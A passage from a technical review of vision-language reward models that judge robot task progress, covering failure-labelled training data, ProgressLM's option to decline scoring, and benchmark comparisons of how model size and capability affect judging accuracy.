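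But VLAC-Cut also gave half of the failed attempts as much credit as a typical success, and it detected few of the cases where something already achieved was lost. It is much larger than most of the other models and differs from them in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure data. ReTVL's experiment with annotated retries is better evidence because it compared models with the same starting point.

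Liang and colleagues suggest labelling failures by cause, since a model that has learned to recognise dropped objects may still miss an object placed neatly in the wrong basket. A developer could then check whether training on wrong placements helps the model detect them without adding false alarms elsewhere. This mostly takes human time, spent running robots that fail and marking what went wrong.

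### Declining to judge

None of these remedies helps if no camera shows the outcome, so the judge needs a way to withhold a score. D&A doesn't provide one, because its prompt calls for a score of zero when all the required objects are missing from the description. A success outside the camera's view could therefore get the same score as a complete failure.

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing approach. The model receives a demonstration of the task, as pictures or written steps, and one new image. It finds the demonstration step closest to the image, decides whether the image comes before or after that step, and gives a completion percentage. If the image doesn't match the demonstration, the model should answer "N/A". The researchers created such cases by altering either the demonstration or the image.

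The 3-billion-parameter model estimated progress from picture demonstrations more accurately than GPT-5, but it wrongly rejected 11.7% of answerable images taken from a different viewpoint than the demonstration, compared with 0.1% of those from the same viewpoint. InternVL3.5-38B, which did not have this training, wrongly rejected 51.3% and 0.5%, respectively. Apparently, these models often mistake a change in camera angle for a different task.

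Liang and colleagues note that the "N/A" reply covers a mismatch with the demonstration, not a missing view. In the wrist-camera video of the bottle opener, the drawer and the robot would match a demonstration, so there may be no mismatch for ProgressLM to reject, even though the image doesn't show whether the opener is in the drawer.

To learn when to decline, a model would need training examples labelled by whether the view shows enough to judge, as RRM-Bench-1K's videos are. Its evaluation would also need to count unnecessary refusals, because a model that always declined would never reward a failure but would be useless.

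### Do stronger models make better judges?

Memmel and colleagues ran D&A with 28 models from four families and found that rank agreement on RBM-EVAL-OOD rose with the price per token, which they used as a measure of capability. With medium reasoning effort, for example, τ was 0.38 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liang and colleagues, on the other hand, found that larger versions of the same reward model scored much like smaller ones:

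| Reward model | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Macro-F1 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 3 and 8 | 0.384 → 0.411 | 0.113 → 0.263 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 4 and 8 | 0.483 → 0.476 | 0.311 → 0.280 |
| RynnValue | 4 and 8 | 0.509 → 0.511 | 0.419 → 0.390 |
| VLAC | 2 and 8 | 0.352 → 0.374 | 0.093 → 0.120 |

Memmel and colleagues measured how well the final scores rank whole attempts, whereas Liang and colleagues' finding is about whether a model detects each rise and fall. A model can get much better at recognising a finished task without getting better at detecting a book dropped halfway through.

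The studies also differ in what they vary. A more expensive general-purpose model usually differs from a cheaper one in training as well as size. The two sizes of a robot reward model learn from similar labels, and if those labels track elapsed time, the larger model will probably just learn to track it more closely. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because even on ranking, the larger version was clearly better in only one of the four pairs.

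More capable general-purpose models can score higher on both measures. With Sequence queries on RRM-Bench-1K, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had τ values of 0.332, 0.559 and 0.646 for ranking attempts, and F1 scores of 0.122, 0.184 and 0.354 for detecting falls. The pattern is less regular for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked attempts better than GPT-6 Luna but was worse at detecting falls.

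TOPReward got worse with more capable models in Memmel and colleagues' tests, partly because the strongest ones require chat formatting or don't reveal token probabilities. D&A needs only text from the model, so a developer can switch to a new model as soon as it comes out. But D&A may become less necessary as models improve. It did no better than a plain prompt on RBM-EVAL-OOD with Gemini 4 Argon, the best-scoring model on that benchmark at 0.734. The researchers suspect that this model had trained on the benchmark, since D&A still improved its results on their own, newer one.
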